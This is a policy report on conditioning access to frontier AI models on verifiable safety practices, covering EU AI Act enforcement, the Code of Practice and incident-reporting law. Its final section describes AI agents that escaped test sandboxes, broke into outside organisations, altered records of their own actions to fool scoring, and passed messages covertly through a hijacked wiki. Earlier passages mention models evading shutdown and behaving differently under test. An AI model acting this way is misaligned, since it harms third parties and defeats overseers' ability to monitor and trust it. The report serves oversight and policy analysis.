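# Making access to frontier AI conditional on verifiable safety practices

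## What it means to make access to an AI model conditional

Access to an AI model is conditional when a government lets people and firms in its territory buy, use or download the model only if the developer meets certain requirements. The developer may have to meet them before offering the model in the country, or to keep it on offer there. Governments have long handled medicines and aircraft this way. The maker produces evidence of safety, and the product cannot go on the market until an independent body has examined that evidence and approved the product. The practice is new for AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) found that AI companies still manage risk on a mostly voluntary basis, and that only a few legal regimes had begun to make parts of that work mandatory.

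The models that prompt such rules are general-purpose. One model can draft a contract, write software, read an image and carry out a series of actions on a computer, whereas older AI systems did a single job. Developers train a model by running very large amounts of data through a network of adjustable numbers, called parameters or "weights", and repeatedly changing those numbers to improve the outputs. Training a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

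A frontier model is a general-purpose model among the most capable of its time, able to cause large-scale harm if people misuse it or lose control of it. The cutoff is a matter of convention. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside audits of AI companies, sets it at one year behind the state of the art. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model belongs to its top class if training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The European Commission (2025), the EU's executive, expects the capability required for that class to change as models improve.

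Very few countries produce such models. According to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), institutions in the United States released 59 notable AI models in 2025, those in China 35, and those in the rest of the world 13. Private companies made 91% of them. American model families include Claude, GPT and Gemini, and Chinese ones include DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi. The Oxford Law Blogs (2024) use the terms "developer states" and "deployer states", the latter being countries whose businesses adapt models that others built.

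An importing country is one whose people and firms use frontier models developed under another country's jurisdiction. Nearly every country fits this definition, including rich ones with strong research. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), by the UK House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, notes that firms headquartered in the United States and China, beyond the reach of UK law, develop most of the most advanced models.

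### How a model reaches a foreign market

AI models are software, so they don't go through customs. The European Commission's guidelines on the AI Act list nine ways of putting a model on the EU market. Most are versions of four routes, which differ in who can still switch the model off once people are using it.

The most direct way to use a model is through the developer's own service. A person opens a chatbot in a browser, or a company's software sends requests to the model through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program use another. The weights stay on machines that the developer controls, and only questions and answers cross the border. The developer can therefore close one account, refuse a whole country or withdraw the model altogether. A foreign government doesn't control those machines, but it can order the developer to stop serving its residents, and it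 can tell app stores and internet providers to block the service. It can also require the developer to have a local representative who can receive its orders. The EU obliges foreign developers to appoint a representative inside the Union before they put a model on the market.

Often a cloud company runs the model in its own data centres and sells access to its own customers. The cloud company can then cut off access too. It often has offices, equipment and public contracts in the importing country, so it has more to lose from defying a local order. Some developers instead copy a model onto a customer's own machines, which is harder to police. Withdrawal then depends on the contract and any technical locks the developer built in.

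Many people use a frontier model without knowing it, because it is built into another product, such as a hospital's note-taking software or a bank's help desk. The seller of the product is usually the easiest party for a government to reach, and a developer that supplies the model through an API can cut off the seller's access. The European Commission generally treats a model as being on the EU market as soon as a product containing it goes on sale there, even if the developer dealt with the product's maker only outside Europe. Without such a rule, a developer could avoid an access condition by selling through an intermediary.

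Access is hardest to make conditional when people can download a model's weights. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its parameters, and anyone can copy, run and alter them. A government can set conditions on publication. Afterwards it can press hosting sites to remove the files or bar local firms from building on them, but existing copies will keep working. The United Nations panel points out that the producer can neither monitor how people use such a model nor revoke their access. Open weights also have advantages for an importing country, since its data can stay at home and no foreign supplier can turn the model off.

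Importing countries currently have little control over the terms of their access to AI. In *Import Imperatives*, a guide to AI strategy for countries other than the two leaders, Anton Leicht says he believes most imported AI arrives as open models, API calls and consumer subscriptions. Buyers of API access and subscriptions can rarely enforce the terms, because young companies set and keep revising them. Leicht recommends government-backed framework agreements with the major developers to secure supply. The same agreements could also include safety requirements, which an importing country could then enforce by contract where it has no statute.

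### Conditions from either end of the trade

An importing country controls little beyond entry to its own market. The exporting country has jurisdiction over the developer, including its staff and machines, and can stop it from supplying a model. According to the Washington think tank Brookings, the US government used that power in June 2026, when an export-control directive required the American developer Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not verify nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for all users until the controls ended.

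An exporter's conditions may have nothing to do with safety in the buyer's country. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* describes a strategy in which a great power attaches conditions to export approvals to bind other countries into alliances and shut its rival out of their markets. The exporter's and the buyer's countries can also impose conditions at the same time, so a model that meets every South Korean requirement may still become unavailable there because of a US government decision.

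### Approval, continuing duties and recognition

An importing country that wants its own safety conditions can require approval before release, impose duties for as long as the model is on sale, or rely on the exporting country's oversight. It can also combine these.

Under pre-release approval, a developer submits its evidence to a regulator and cannot release the model until the regulator agrees. In early 2026, Bengio and colleagues found no established way to check, before release, a developer's own decision that a risk is acceptable. Demand for such checks is likely to grow. In *Trust but Verify*, a study of California's frontier AI law, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) expect many governments to want confidence in a model's safety testing before they allow its deployment.

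A regulator can grant approval in stages. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI offers staged access as one possible safety measure, according to the *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025). The developer starts by giving vetted users access through an API, without releasing the weights, and admits more users as monitoring results come in. For open-weight models, approval before release is the obvious design, because nobody can stop them after publication. It is also the most demanding design, because the regulator needs people who can judge the evidence, and the UN panel found that most governments lack them, even in advanced economies. Developers also keep updating their models after launch, so an approval can become outdated.

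Under continuing duties, a developer can launch a model when it chooses but must meet obligations for as long as the model is on sale, with removal from the market as the final sanction. The EU's AI Act follows this pattern. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that developers of the most capable models must evaluate them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and misuse. These duties began to apply in August 2025, and the Commission's power to enforce them began a year later, according to its *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. A regulator working this way learns how a model behaves with real users, which no test before launch can fully show. But harm may occur before any sanction, and removing a model from the market does little about weights that people have already downloaded.

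With recognition, the importing country judges whether the exporting country's government supervises its developers well enough and, if so, accepts the models that pass there instead of examining each one itself. It can issue a comparability finding, a ruling that the foreign regime works as well as the domestic one though its rules may differ. Or two countries can agree on mutual recognition, where each accepts the other's tests or approvals in place of its own. Small countries have the most to gain, since judging one or two governments takes far fewer specialists than judging dozens of models. So far, however, they have little to recognise. The UN panel found no comparable evaluation standards across jurisdictions, and the fullest working examples of this design come from aviation and seafood.

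### The evidence a condition can ask for

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it tends to behave, or how well its safeguards work. Testers might check whether a model gives a novice usable help in making a biological weapon. In 2025, several developers could not rule that out for their new models and released them with additional safeguards.

An incident report is a notice to an authority that something has already gone wrong. Laws and codes usually require one only for serious incidents, which cause or nearly cause grave harm. For example, if an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks by itself using software tools) broke into a hospital's database and disabled it, the developer would have to tell the regulator what had happened and how it was responding.

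Controllability evidence concerns whether people can monitor, correct, restrict and shut down a model, and whether the model resists. A simple test is to give a model a task, tell it that a shutdown is coming, and record what it does. The UN panel cites laboratory cases in which models violated their safety instructions to avoid shutdown.

### Why the evidence has to be verifiable

A developer can back a safety claim with a promise, a published policy, a document or a test result, and outsiders can check some of these far more thoroughly than others. If a developer promises to test a model before release, outsiders can check only its later conduct, most of which they cannot see. A published policy gives them a fixed text to examine. Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, describing how they plan to manage risks as their models grow more capable. A reader can compare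 versions of a framework and notice if a threshold has been removed, but cannot tell from the text whether the company follows it.

Officials can check a document filed with a regulator for gaps and contradictions, demand further detail and, if the law allows, punish a false statement. But a complete and consistent document may still describe poor tests. A test result is stronger evidence because anyone with access to the same model can try to reproduce it.

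For proprietary models, that proviso is the main difficulty. The UN panel observes that companies largely design the evaluations of their own models and that government experts see mainly the test data developers choose to share, so assurance of safety "largely depends on developer goodwill". *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes that independent experts verify developers' claims, with deep and secure access to non-public information. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, has relied on voluntary arrangements. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee warns that these do not guarantee access before release, disclosure of incidents, or action when the public and company assessments differ. Open-weight models have the opposite problem, since any competent laboratory can test them but nobody can withdraw them.

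Even with access, a regulator can confirm that a test took place and had the reported result, and still be wrong about the model. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap", in which results before release do not reliably predict a model's usefulness or risk in practice. Models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and may behave differently in each. When a red team (testers who act as attackers) finds no weakness, that may be because it had too little time or access.

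### Four questions for every case

Access conditions for AI models, airlines and fish look very unlike one another. Four questions make them comparable:

- What does the condition require?
- Who checks that the supplier meets it?
- What happens if the supplier fails?
- Can the supplier walk away?

Any regulation has requirements, checks and penalties. Walking away is a separate question because an importing country may need the model more than the developer needs the market. Nobody can stockpile AI capability, as Leicht points out, and firms left with weaker systems risk losing ground to foreign rivals. Buying together might help importing countries. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* includes the option of a coalition of countries that agrees on standards for procuring AI and pools its purchasing power, though such coalitions are hard to hold together and their members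 may still want frontier models for some purposes.

The EU's guidelines already cover the case where a developer has clearly and unequivocally excluded the Union from the distribution and use of its model. If another firm builds that model into a product and sells it there anyway, that firm becomes responsible for the model instead of the developer. This closes a loophole, but it puts the duties on a company that may know little about how the developer trained or tested the model.

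Leicht argues in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong* that importers' attempts to constrain foreign developers through domestic law are faltering, with the EU AI Act as the prime example. That argument is about efforts to change how American companies develop AI. Keeping a model off one market until its developer produces certain evidence is a smaller aim, and it can succeed even if the developer changes nothing elsewhere.

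## The EU AI Act and the power to remove a model from the market

The European Union is the largest market that imports most of its frontier models, and since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has had the power to take a model off sale there. The power comes from the AI Act, which applies in all 27 member states. Much of the Act concerns "high-risk" uses of AI, such as screening job applicants. The EU has postponed those rules until December 2027, or August 2028 for AI inside regulated products, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*. The rules for general-purpose models stayed on schedule. The Commission enforces them through its AI Office, so a foreign developer deals with one regulator instead of 27.

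### Which developers and models the Act covers

The duties fall on a model's "provider", meaning whoever develops the model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market. The European Commission applies the rules regardless of where the provider is based or whether it charges for the model. OpenAI in the United States and Alibaba in China therefore have the same duties as Mistral AI in France. The Commission also treats a model as being on the market if a company uses it for internal processes that are essential to a product it supplies to others, or that affect the rights of people in the EU.

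Nearly all of the burden of compliance falls on the foreign developer, because a European company that adapts a foreign model rarely becomes a provider itself. The company becomes one only if the adaptation uses more than a third of the computing that went into the original, and even then it has to document only its own changes.

The amount of computing used to train a model also determines how many duties apply. The Commission normally regards a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations and it can produce language, images or video. Training a model with one billion parameters on a large dataset takes roughly that many operations. If training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a hundred times as many, the Act presumes that the model belongs to its top class, models with systemic risk, meaning a risk of harm across the EU market, for example to public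 health or security.

A developer can't keep a model out of that class just by training it efficiently. Under Article 51 of the consolidated Act, a model also belongs there if technical tests show that its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, or if the Commission designates it. The Commission can do this on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel, a body of 60 independent experts.

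Developers are responsible for tracking whether a model crosses the threshold. Article 52 gives them two weeks to notify the Commission after it does, or after they learn that it will. Since developers plan training runs of this size in advance, the notice should normally arrive before training ends. In the same notice, a developer can argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. If the Commission rejects the argument, the duties apply from the moment the model met the threshold, so a weak argument doesn't delay them. A developer whose model the Commission has designated can ask for a reassessment after six months, but only with new reasons. The Commission must also publish and update a list of the models in the class.

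### What Articles 53 to 55 require

Article 53 applies to every general-purpose model. The developer must:

- keep technical documentation on how it trained, tested and evaluated the model, and give it to the AI Office on request;
- give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limits;
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law; and
- publish a summary of the content it used for training.

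Article 54 also requires foreign developers to appoint a representative in the EU. Developers of free and open-source models do not have to keep the documentation or appoint a representative unless the model poses systemic risk. A foreign developer that publishes the weights of a frontier model therefore has the same duties as one that sells access.

Article 55 requires developers of models with systemic risk to evaluate their models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents without undue delay, and secure both the models and the machines that hold them. Evaluations must use standardised protocols and state-of-the-art tools, and include adversarial testing (red-teaming). The risk assessment must cover the model's development, release and use. Developers of models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

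None of these articles sets an acceptable level of risk or specifies a test that a model has to pass, so a developer that read only the Act would struggle to know how much evaluation is enough. Much of the practical detail is in the separate Code of Practice.

### What the Code of Practice adds

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* is voluntary. Independent experts drafted it, and the Commission published it in July 2025 in three chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) explains how a developer can meet its duties under Article 55.

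A company that signs the chapter must write a safety framework that sets out tiers of risk, the criteria for deciding whether a risk is acceptable, and the safeguards needed at each tier. The framework must also include an estimate of when the company will have a model above the highest tier its models have reached so far. This estimate gives regulators in importing countries some warning of what foreign laboratories are about to produce.

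The company must finalize its framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission about a model and at least two weeks before launch. It then has five business days to give the AI Office an unredacted copy, so the AI Office could have as little as a week to read a new framework before launch.

Before launch, the company must also carry out a full risk assessment, in which it identifies the systemic risks, analyses each one and decides whether the risks are acceptable. If they aren't, it adds safeguards and repeats the assessment. During development it runs lighter tests at trigger points it chose in advance, such as a certain amount of training compute. After launch it monitors the model and reviews the framework at least every 12 months, or sooner if, for example, a serious incident suggests that the risks are no longer acceptable.

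The Code's weak point is that each company writes and applies its own criteria for acceptable risk. The Code requires a "state-of-the-art" framework, which gives the AI Office grounds to object to a poor one. But two companies could still reach opposite decisions about release from the same test results while both following their frameworks.

The results go into a Model Report, which the company must prepare for the AI Office before it places the model on the market. Signatories commit to deciding for themselves whether to proceed, based on their own finding about risk, but do not commit to waiting for the AI Office to agree (full text in Zacherl 2025, *Code of Practice*). Companies must also publish summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports where necessary. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* calls these a significant improvement, since several companies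 had previously released no framework at all.

The Code requires companies to have qualified external evaluators assess the model, in addition to their own testers. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) sets out two exceptions. A company doesn't need external evaluators if it has shown that the model is as safe as a comparable one, or if it made reasonable efforts to find qualified evaluators and failed. Because of the second exception, a shortage of qualified evaluators would weaken the rule.

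Evaluators must get deeper access than customers do. It can include the model's activations (the signals passing through its network), its logits (the scores it assigns to each possible next word) and its chain of thought (the text it writes while working through a problem). It can also include the version with the fewest safeguards. If a model won't explain how to culture a pathogen, a tester with ordinary access can't easily tell whether it lacks the knowledge or was trained to refuse, but a tester with a version that rarely refuses can find out.

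The Code's security commitment covers theft, unauthorised access and unauthorised release. It lasts until the company publishes the weights or securely deletes them. A model is exempt if it is less capable than a model that anyone can already download, since a thief would gain little by stealing it. The exemption will cover more models as open-weight models improve.

### Who has signed, and what signing changes

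The European Commission lists 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it has to show in some other way that it meets the transparency and copyright duties. Meta has not signed, and the list does not include DeepSeek, Alibaba or Moonshot, which develop leading Chinese models.

Signing the Code changes how the AI Office supervises a developer, but it doesn't change the developer's legal duties, and following the Code isn't conclusive proof of meeting them. The European Commission concentrates on whether signatories keep to the Code. Other developers have to explain how their own measures satisfy the Act, for instance by comparing them with the Code point by point. They can also expect more requests for information and for access to their models, because the AI Office knows less about what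 they do. The Commission has to take a company's commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine. A signatory can withdraw at any time, but it would then come under the same closer scrutiny as other developers.

The Code works best for the American laboratories that already publish safety frameworks. The leading Chinese developers, whose models often reach Europe as downloads, have not signed it. Supervising each of them will probably take the AI Office more work than supervising a signatory.

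### From an information request to a recall

The Commission's powers range from requesting information to removing a model from the market. Under Article 91, it can request the documentation a developer must keep and any other information it needs to assess compliance. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, the information required, the deadline, and the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The scientific panel can ask the Commission to make a request.

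Under Article 92, the AI Office can evaluate a model directly after consulting the AI Board, on which the member states sit. It can do this to check compliance when the developer's answers are insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the scientific panel. When investigating a systemic risk, it need not send an information request first. The Commission can appoint independent experts to do the testing and demand access to the model, including its source code, through an API or other technical means.

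The Commission's strongest powers are in Article 93, which lets it request that a developer comply with its basic duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. In ordinary product law, a withdrawal stops further supply, and a recall also covers copies customers already have. The two are nearly the same for a model that runs on the developer's own machines, but a recall of downloaded weights would depend on thousands of users deleting their copies.

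The Commission can order a developer to reduce a risk only if an earlier evaluation raised "serious and substantiated concern". The provision on restricting, withdrawing or recalling a model includes only the general requirement that the measure be necessary and appropriate. On a plain reading, a developer therefore can't prevent its model's removal by blocking the evaluation, though the Commission would have less evidence to defend its decision.

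At each of these stages the AI Office may begin with a "structured dialogue" with the developer, but the developer has no right to insist on one. If the developer offers during these talks to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the matter.

Some of the procedure was still in draft in spring 2026. PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* (2026) describes detailed rules that the Commission published in March and planned to adopt by the end of June. Under the draft, the Commission would consider shared ownership, staff and contracts when judging whether an outside expert is independent. Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules* reports that the Commission could also order interim measures in urgent cases where there is a risk of serious damage to health or safety.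 Interim measures matter for AI agents because an agent could do a great deal of harm in the months a full evaluation might take.

### What it would cost to refuse access

Suppose a developer has a worldwide turnover of €20 billion and sells a model with systemic risk in the EU. The AI Office asks for its test results on cyberattacks. The developer gives incomplete answers, so the Commission requests access to the model through an API, including a version with few safeguards, and sets a deadline. The developer refuses to provide access.

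Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a developer for refusing access without showing that the model is dangerous. It must find that the developer acted intentionally or negligently, and it must send the developer its preliminary findings and give it a chance to respond. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore be fined up to €600 million. The €15 million figure matters only for developers with a turnover below €500 million.

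The actual fine could be much lower, since it depends on the nature, gravity and duration of the breach and must be proportionate. The developer can challenge it before the EU's Court of Justice, which may cancel, reduce or increase it.

For this developer, €600 million is about 11 days of turnover. The Act bases the maximum fine on the previous year's turnover, so the burden is lighter for a company that is growing quickly. If turnover had since doubled to €40 billion, the maximum fine would be 1.5% of current turnover. A developer that expected an evaluation to go very badly might rather pay the fine than undergo it.

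Even if the developer paid the fine, the Commission could then use Article 93 to ask it to restrict or withdraw the model, and could fine it separately for ignoring that request. Losing the European market could cost a company with many customers there far more than €600 million. Article 93 is therefore the stronger threat, provided the developer believes the Commission would use it.

### What the Commission has done since August 2026

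The Commission first used its formal powers within a month. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates the first requests to 24 August 2026. Mätzler is a lawyer whose firm represents model developers before the AI Office. An article on the legal site Mondaq gives 29 August, but that can't be right, because Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reported on the requests on 26 August. By then more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received one.

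One set of requests covered safety and security, including external evaluations, protection of the models and monitoring after release. The other covered copyright and the summaries of training content that some developers had not published. Developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their Article 55 duties.

The AI Office titled the documents "Simple request for information". For models, failure to comply with an information request is a ground for a fine under Article 101. Mondaq explains that answering a simple request is optional for some AI products built on top of models, although a misleading answer can still lead to a fine.

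Accounts differ on whether the leading American laboratories received requests. Mondaq cites reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, confirmed that developers of some of the most advanced models had received them. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the requests went mainly to companies not yet in informal contact with the AI Office. The Commission said it was talking to OpenAI and Anthropic but did not say whether either had received a request.

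The Commission went further at its daily press briefing on 11 September. Asked about incidents involving OpenAI's agents, the spokesman Thomas Regnier replied that it was high time for developers to get their advanced models under control, and that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". The Act already gave the Commission this power, but Cornelißen notes that the Commission had not previously raised a recall in connection with particular incidents. The Commission declined to say which versions of the models were available in the EU, which makes it hard to work out what a recall would cover.

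By the day before the briefing, the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was testing OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Mythos 5, which the company had suspended in June. The tests let an EU body judge for itself what two leading American models can do in cybersecurity, instead of relying on the companies' reports. The AI Office or experts appointed by the Commission conduct evaluations under Article 92, so ENISA's tests do not by themselves count as one.

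As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have restricted, withdrawn or recalled any model, or fined a developer under these rules. The publicly known formal steps are requests for information. In November, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about safety incidents, and a group of organisations was still urging it to move on to evaluations, removal from the market and fines.

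### Dialogue or full enforcement

In the year before the European Commission's formal powers began, its AI Office held "technical compliance dialogues" with developers about how they assess and reduce risk. The Commission calls these a "first tool of choice" and planned to continue or intensify them after 2 August. It keeps its formal powers for cases where dialogue isn't enough.

There are practical reasons for this. Testing methods are still changing, and an official who can ask an engineer what a result means may learn more than one who sends a questionnaire. Dialogue can also produce changes in weeks, without a court case. The AI Office is also small. It had 145 staff in six teams, with 34 people in regulation and compliance and 38 in AI safety, according to a Commission official cited in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026).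 The Commission must also expect retaliation from Washington, where President Trump has attacked EU fines on American companies.

Critics reply that developers will cooperate in a dialogue only if they expect tougher measures if they don't. Before the powers took effect, researchers and civil-society groups asked the Commission to use them "with confidence and resolve". Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the organisations behind the appeal, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably shape enforcement for years. She wanted the AI Office to focus on the few companies with the most capable models and to act without waiting for a major incident. Several incidents involving AI agents became public in the following weeks. The formal response in those months consisted of questions.

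The November appeal to EU leaders concerned the quality of the evidence as well as the willingness to punish. It came from The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, together with two members of the European Parliament and researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell. According to a summary in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the signatories point out that the most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations. They want the EU to build the capacity to verify those declarations, for example on compute use and evaluation results.

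This criticism seems harder to answer than the call for fines, because it applies at every stage of the regime, from the developer's count of its own training compute to its assessment of the remaining risk. More dialogue would give the AI Office a fuller account, but that account would still come from the developer. A formal request helps somewhat, because a false answer is itself a ground for a fine. If a developer gave a misleading answer in informal talks, the Commission would have to base its case on something else, such as the general duty to cooperate.

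The Act already provides most of the legal means to check what developers report. Article 53 requires documentation of computing resources and energy consumption, so investigators could compare a compute figure with the electricity that the training run would have needed. They could use Article 92 to repeat a developer's evaluations on the same model. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) explains that the AI Office also opened a secure channel for whistleblowers and another for companies that build on the models when it began enforcement. An engineer who knows that a company left a bad result out of its Model Report can tell the regulator about the omission, which no document review would reveal. According to Mondaq, the AI Office can also inspect premises and interview people in cases involving AI products that a developer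 builds on its own model.

The AI Office has too few staff to check developers' evaluations. Repeating a serious evaluation takes specialists in cyberattacks, biology or the behaviour of AI agents, and developers release new models every few months. The Commission has proposed 38 more posts, subject to the EU's 2027 budget. Even if all 38 went to the compliance and safety teams, those teams would have 110 people in total. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by Pour Demain that recommends at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. Until it has more staff, the AI Office will probably have to choose a few models to examine closely and accept the developers' own accounts of the others.

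## Incident reporting after the AI agent breaches of 2026

An importing country doesn't need to build a laboratory or hire many specialists to require developers to report serious incidents, because the developers already hold the evidence. But reporting works only if developers notice an incident and then admit to it. A series of break-ins by AI agents in 2026 showed how often developers fail to notice.

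### The breaches and who noticed them

Hugging Face is an American company whose website hosts AI models and datasets. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model that it never intended to release. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, agents running on these models broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July, ran code on 41 production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. METR and Redwood Research, two research groups that analysed the agents' behaviour at OpenAI's request, found that about 700 agents took part, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026).

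OpenAI had been getting warnings for weeks. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using the internet when it was not allowed to. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert about agents probing the internal network, and the staff on call advised that the test could continue. On 5 July, responders found that agents had gained administrator control of an internal system. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses it had found and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July, but agents were back on the internet the next day.

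Hugging Face detected the break-in independently and announced it on 16 July, before anyone had traced it to OpenAI. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer asking whether the attack had affected its data. OpenAI connected the attack to its own agents only on 20 July, after another alert led its staff to Hugging Face login details that the agents had collected. It told Hugging Face that day and the public on 21 July, eight weeks after its staff had first seen an agent using the internet without permission.

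Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found that its Claude models had broken into three organisations, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude breached three companies during security tests* (2026). SC Media's *Anthropic Claude models compromised 3 companies during testing* reports that the break-ins occurred in six runs, four of them against the same organisation. The earliest break-ins took place in April, and two of the three victims had not noticed, according to State of AI's *Anthropic Says Claude Models Breached Three Organizations During Cybersecurity Tests* (2026). Anthropic published its findings on 30 July, about three months after the first break-in.

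Two more cases became public in September. OpenAI's agents had taken over a dormant German-language wiki in Graz, Austria, and written roughly 18,000 posts there over two months to pass messages to one another. Outside researchers discovered this, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. OpenAI confirmed it on 5 September, although its leadership had known for weeks. On 11 September, researchers published evidence that OpenAI's agents had also attacked RubyGems, a public library of software for the Ruby programming language. Cornelißen dates that attack to May, so the public did not hear of it for at least three months.

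### What developers have to report

The EU's AI Act requires developers only to report serious incidents "without undue delay", but the Code of Practice gives signatories five days to report a cybersecurity breach and fifteen to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The Commission issued a reporting template in November 2025, but the AI Office doesn't have to publish the reports it receives. A developer that fails to report risks a fine under the Act of up to 3% of worldwide turnover.

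California's law matters abroad because most of the leading American developers are based in the state. Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, requires them to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours, according to the text on CounselStack.

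Few events count as critical safety incidents under this law. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) describes the threshold as deaths, injuries or the "materialization of a catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk means, for example, 50 or more deaths or more than $1 billion of damage. The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, has one category that doesn't depend on harm. It covers a model that deceives its developer to evade controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

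The public will learn little from these reports. From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services will publish an annual summary that combines the incidents and removes the names, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs AI transparency bill prioritizing safety* (2025). The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for violations.

New York's RAISE Act follows California's law in most respects but has a much shorter reporting deadline of 72 hours, as CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes. The act takes effect in January 2027. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, her office announced that a new unit in the state's Department of Financial Services would oversee developers and publish annual reports. The maximum penalty would be $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

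### The Hugging Face breach under three sets of rules

The table below treats all three sets of rules as if they had been fully in force in July 2026. In the second row, the deadlines run from 20 July, when OpenAI found the link to its agents. The third row assumes that developers also had to report warning signs, so the deadlines run from the 27 June alert.

| | EU AI Act and Code | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
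|---|---|---|---|
| Did OpenAI have to report the breach? | Disputed, because the main model was never on the market | Probably not, since there were no known deaths, injuries or billion-dollar losses | Probably not, if New York applies a similar definition |
| Deadline counted from 20 July | 25 July | 4 August | 23 July |
| Deadline counted from 27 June | 2 July | 12 July | 30 June |

The EU rules come closest to covering the breach, because they set a separate deadline for reporting cybersecurity breaches. However, Article 2(8) of the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, concludes that the breach probably falls outside the reporting duty, since the affected model was unreleased and the test was internal. Küsters adds that this gap is structural, because developers run their most demanding tests before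 release.

One answer to this is that GPT-5.6 Sol also took part in the attack. European DIGITAL SME Alliance's *After an AI broke into Hugging Face* points out that this model is a released product, available in Europe, whose developer has a duty to report serious incidents. Another is that Article 55 requires developers to assess risks that arise during development. According to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*, people familiar with the Commission's plans say the breaches could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. This second argument might allow the Commission to fine a developer for the breach, but it wouldn't create a duty to report the next one.

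California's law, as posted on CounselStack, covers incidents "pertaining to one or more of its frontier models" and doesn't mention release, so an unreleased model is less of an obstacle there. The harm threshold is a larger obstacle. OpenAI might still have had to report under the deception category, because METR and Redwood found that the agents altered records of their own actions to fool the test's automatic scoring system. But California would also have to show that this materially raised the risk of a catastrophe, which OpenAI could reasonably dispute.

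The third row of the table shows what a duty to report warning signs might have achieved. New York's and the EU's deadlines would have passed before the agents got back onto the internet on 8 July, and California's would have fallen in the middle of the attack. An early report would not have stopped anything by itself, since OpenAI's staff had looked at the alert and let the test go on, but it would have given someone outside the company a reason to ask why they did.

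The other incidents expose different gaps. The agents in Graz stole nothing and did no measurable damage, so according to The Next Web there is no obvious deadline for reporting what they did. For Anthropic's break-ins, the problem is when the deadline starts. California's runs from discovery, so even if the law had covered a break-in in April, a report filed in early August could have been on time.

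### How the EU followed up

OpenAI and Anthropic both told the Commission about the first breaches before they told the public. Officials confirmed this at a briefing on 31 July, according to The Indian Express's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. The day before the briefing, Soares had reported that the European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which represents small technology firms, complained that Europe had responded with silence.

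OpenAI later filed a formal incident report about the Graz wiki, as the Commission confirmed on 7 September. Its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said such reports are "not just a tick-box" and that companies must be precise about the measures they plan to take. He wouldn't say when the report had arrived, so outsiders can't judge whether OpenAI filed it without undue delay.

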